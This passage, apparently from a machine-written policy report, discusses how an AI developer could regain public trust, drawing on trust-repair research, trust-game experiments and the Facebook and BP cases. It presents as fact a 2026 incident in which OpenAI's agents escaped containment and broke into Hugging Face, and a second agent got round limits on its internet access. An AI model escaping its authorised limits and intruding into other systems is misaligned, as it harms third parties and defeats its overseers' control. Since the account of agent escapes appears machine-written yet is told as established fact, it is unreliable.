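The breach of July 2026 was mainly a failure of ability, since OpenAI failed to contain its agents rather than deciding to attack another company. The hiring experiment suggests that admitting such a failure is the right response, especially because the victim had evidence of the intrusion. OpenAI did disclose that its agents were involved.

OpenAI's next steps fit the first part of Gillespie and Dietz's theory, preventing a repeat. Following the two-week halt in August, it paused training again in September after another agent got round the limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

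Shelving a nearly finished model is better evidence of caution than a statement, because a careless company would rather have the revenue. But outsiders should not give OpenAI's decision full credit, because a model that ignores its limits is also a poor product, and businesses might not have wanted it. The decision would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's principles if the model had been safe enough for customers but dangerous to other people.

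The September incident probably matters more for trust than either pause. One escape can happen to a competent company, but after a second, people may doubt that the company can control its agents at all, or conclude that it knew the risk and carried on. If they conclude that it knew, they are questioning its integrity rather than its ability, and that loss of trust is harder to repair. People may not see it this way, since OpenAI could answer that it stopped training both times.

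Some people had also lost trust in OpenAI before July. Anyone who thinks the company misled its safety researchers about computing power is like a player whose partner has already lied. Others first heard of OpenAI's safety problems when its agents broke into Hugging Face. If people respond as the players in the game did, a new promise could quickly reassure those who had only just heard of the problems but do almost nothing for those who had already lost trust.

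The main new promise is the offer by OpenAI and Anthropic to have outside evaluators work inside the companies continuously, instead of testing one model before release. Gillespie and Dietz expect a voluntary constraint like this to persuade people more than one imposed by a government. People tend to think that a company under orders is only avoiding punishment and will look for a way around the rules.

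But the offer is another voluntary pledge, from two companies that have disappointed people over earlier ones. The companies could easily make it checkable by naming the evaluators, giving a starting date and publishing the contract. As with any audit, the terms on access and publication matter most. Without them, "embedded evaluators" could mean anything from a real inspection to little more than permission to visit.

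None of the poll results described earlier cover trust in OpenAI both before and after July, so they don't show whether it has changed. Morning Consult's monthly figures would show any sharp change, but the cause would be hard to identify because there were several incidents and two pauses in three months.

### Which factors matter, and how good the evidence is

No study has tracked trust in an AI company after a broken pledge. The ratings below therefore describe how strong the evidence is in the settings where researchers collected it, and all of it is weaker when applied to AI.

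| Factor | What the evidence suggests | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | After three honest rounds, earlier lies still cut the share of players who trusted the partner by 36 points (Schweitzer and colleagues) | Strong for slow recovery, weak for permanent loss |
| Repetition | Makes repair harder, according to theory | Weak, because the game combined it with lying |
| Admission | Helps after a mistake or proven guilt, and can hurt after an unproven charge of dishonesty (Kim and colleagues) | Fairly strong for individuals, untested for AI companies |
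| Penalty | Compensation works better than words alone, and punishment helps (Gillespie and Dietz) | Moderate, from a few experiments |
| Outside verification | People value it, but an assessor can miss the main problem, as at Facebook | Moderate that people value it, weak that it restores trust |
| Available alternatives | Affect whether people leave more than whether they trust | Suggestive, from Facebook and BP |
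| Time | Helps if people can see good conduct | Fairly strong over a few rounds, weak over years |

The evidence on penalties comes from experiments that Gillespie and Dietz summarise. In one, offers to make amends restored cooperation better than an apology or explanation alone. In another, punishing and regulating the offender both increased trust. In a third, consumers regained some confidence in an organisation that voluntarily introduced monitoring and sanctions for itself. An AI developer could combine these measures in a guarantee like the one suggested earlier, with an evaluator deciding when the developer has to pay, so that people would have less need to judge the developer's character.

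Whether people can go elsewhere affects how trust is repaired as well as how a company is punished for losing it. If people can't leave, a company loses little money by staying distrusted, so it has less reason to spend any on regaining trust. But people who stay can see whether the company improves, as the players in the game could, while people who leave may never find out. Users who stayed on Facebook, however, could see little of how it handled data.

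Recovery over time doesn't by itself show that trust has returned. In the game, trust returned because players watched their partner behave well. BP's prices recovered within months, though drivers had seen hardly any new evidence about how it ran its wells. They may have forgiven BP, lost interest, or never cared much about anything except the price. The reason is unimportant to a company that wants its customers back, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to rely on a developer's next pledge, because people forgetting the last breach is no evidence that the developer will keep its word.
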